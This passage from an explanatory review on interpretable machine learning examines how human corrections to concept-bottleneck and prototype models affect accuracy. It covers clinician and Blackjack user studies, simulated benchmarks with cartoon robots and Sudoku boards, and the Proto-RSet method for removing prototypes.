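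Making changes may also have helped the doctors judge how much to trust the model. On the images they edited, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. Participants who made no changes agreed with it 81.8% of the time, which suggests they trusted it too much. With so few participants, the difference may also reflect which images the doctors chose to edit.

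Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards. With a deliberately weakened model, players who corrected its concepts chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who could have corrected them but didn't. But across all groups, corrections didn't significantly improve accuracy. The sparrow researchers point out that each group had only 13 players and that the interface used sliders for concepts that are simply true or false, which may have confused people.

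### Perfect corrections and real ones

Gains are larger and more consistent in simulations. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), editing concepts to match stored labels raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2% on the bird dataset CUB and from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet. Even so, the edits made 9.9% of the previously correct bird predictions wrong. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) corrected every wrong concept in a model for cancer images, which raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for breast masses. This test assumes that someone already knows which concepts are wrong, a limitation stated in the paper.

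These gains are in the model's output, while the studies with people measure the person's final decision, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The gains should also be smaller when corrections come from people instead of stored labels, because people leave many errors alone, as the sparrow study found, and are often unsure. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) simulated users who enter a probability, such as 0.7 for a lung lesion, instead of a firm yes. Even a little uncertainty made corrections much less useful to models that had learned from firm labels. Training on uncertain labels helped, although too much uncertainty in training did harm. Collins and colleagues also collected people's own probabilities for the attributes in CUB photographs, so that others can test models on real human uncertainty.

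Another problem is how to judge whether a model responds well to corrections. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, separate the harm $\mathcal H$ that corrections do to some predictions from the useful gain $\mathcal G$ they bring to others:

$$\text{loss after correction} = \text{loss before} + \mathcal H - \mathcal G.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each start with a loss of 0.60. Corrections to the first bring a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.15, so its final loss is 0.50. Corrections to the second bring a harm of 0.02 and a gain of 0.08, so its final loss is 0.54. The second model looks safer to correct because corrections do less harm, but its user is worse off because the final loss is higher.

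Lai and colleagues found this pattern in breast ultrasound, using concept labels from two specialists and a senior reader who settled their disagreements. Training against the worst possible correction, instead of the average one, reduced harm but gave up more gain in all 21 comparisons. They also retested the training loss that Verghese and colleagues proposed to stop partial corrections from making predictions worse. It reduced harm for all 80 lists of bird concepts, but it also raised the prediction loss for all 80. Almost all of that increase was present before any correction, and a model that starts out worse has less to lose from being corrected.

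### Robots for decision support

With real data, it's hard to tell whether corrections fail because of the model, the concept list or the labels. *Measuring What Matters* therefore offers two artificial tasks in which researchers know the exact rule that connects concepts to labels. One represents decision support, where an expert makes the final decision with the model's help. The other represents automation, where the model handles routine cases and passes the rest to a person.

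The decision-support task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time, and a bottleneck with the correct list of concepts was right 84.5%. The table shows how corrections changed the bottleneck's accuracy. The simulated expert was right about each concept 80% of the time.

| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect corrections | Simulated expert | Language model |
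|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All uncertain ones | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

With perfect corrections, the bottleneck was 4 points ahead of the ordinary network. When a fallible expert corrected one concept, the bottleneck roughly matched the network, but it fell behind with more corrections because they introduced new mistakes.

The language model was also right about roughly 80% of the concepts, but its corrections were far less useful. Most of its mistakes were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sources' answers about knees, the language model's corrections gave the larger gains. A real expert may also get the knees wrong, since the researchers note that neither people nor networks can make them out at low resolution.

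Corrections were least useful when the concept list was wrong. One list named only the six foot types that appeared in the training pictures, although 40% of the test robots had other types. Even after perfect corrections, the bottleneck was about 2 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Three designs that pass extra information to the head didn't beat the ordinary network either.

Corrections usually made predictions worse when software had chosen or labelled the concepts. In one case, perfect corrections lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The researchers traced this to leakage by rounding each of the model's own concept scores to yes or no. The rounding corrected no errors, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the heads must have depended on the exact scores.

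### Sudoku for automation

The automation task is to check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model may defer boards it is unsure about, but it has to be right on 99% of those it decides. A person can then check some of the concepts on a deferred board, which may let the model decide after all. The benchmark measures the work saved as

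$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards decided} - \text{share of concepts a person checks}.$$

For an ordinary bottleneck and clear images, the results were as follows.

| Concepts checked per deferred board | Boards decided | Work saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% |
| All | 88.5% | 74.5% |

Most of the saving came before anyone checked a concept. Checking a few concepts may have helped slightly, but the improvement was small compared with the variation between training runs. Checking all of them took more work than it saved.

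An ordinary network saved only 2.6% of the work, probably because it had to learn the whole rule at once instead of 27 simpler ones. The researchers expect similar results for checking forms, where many conditions must also hold together. But small errors add up. If a model makes independent mistakes on 1% of concepts, about 24% of boards contain at least one mistake, and at 3%, 56% of boards do. With blurrier images, the bottleneck's saving without any checks fell from 79.8% to 58.8%.

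### Removing a bad prototype

A correction to one prediction doesn't stop the model from making the same mistake tomorrow. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, let users correct the model itself by removing prototypes. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and finds many heads that work almost equally well. If $w^*$ is the best set of weights and $\ell^*$ its loss, the acceptable heads are approximately those with

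$$(w-w^*)^{\top}H(w-w^*) \le 2(\theta-\ell^*),$$

where $\theta$ is the highest loss the developer will accept and $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. To remove a prototype, the software looks for an acceptable head in which its weight is zero. If there is none, it warns the user.

Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They asked 31 laypeople to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Participants removed 81 prototypes on average in about 34 minutes, and validation accuracy fell by 0.5 points. The computing took 2.1 minutes, compared with 94 minutes for an earlier method that retrains the network.

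People without training can clean up a head when they know what to look for. They might not have noticed the squares without instructions, and they couldn't have seen the compression marks that misled ProtoPNet in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Cleaning up the head also leaves the backbone unchanged, so the remaining prototypes could still respond partly to the squares.

In a skin cancer model, the researchers removed nine of the ten prototypes that looked irrelevant or redundant, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software warned against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They could see from the readable head that the model depended on a suspicious prototype, but they couldn't fix that by changing the head alone.

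### Anticipating failure

A study can show that a readable head helps people anticipate failure only if it asks them to predict what the model will do before they see the result, preferably on unfamiliar data. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nearly does this. Two groups of 25 people saw situations from a car-racing game, with different explanations, and rated whether the program driving the car would operate safely. The groups gave similar ratings in familiar situations. The researchers conclude that prototypes helped people anticipate failures in new ones, but this is one small study of one game.

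The best example of what people can do with a readable head is still Wong and colleagues' prediction that adding one word could make Debiased-BERT accept an insult. But they were experts looking for faults, and their prediction was easy to test.

When a robot had an unfamiliar type of foot, every foot concept on the list was false, even though the robot plainly had feet. An attentive user could take this as a warning that the list didn't cover this robot and ignore the prediction. An ordinary network would give no such warning. Nobody has yet tested whether ordinary users notice the warning, but researchers could use the robots to find out.
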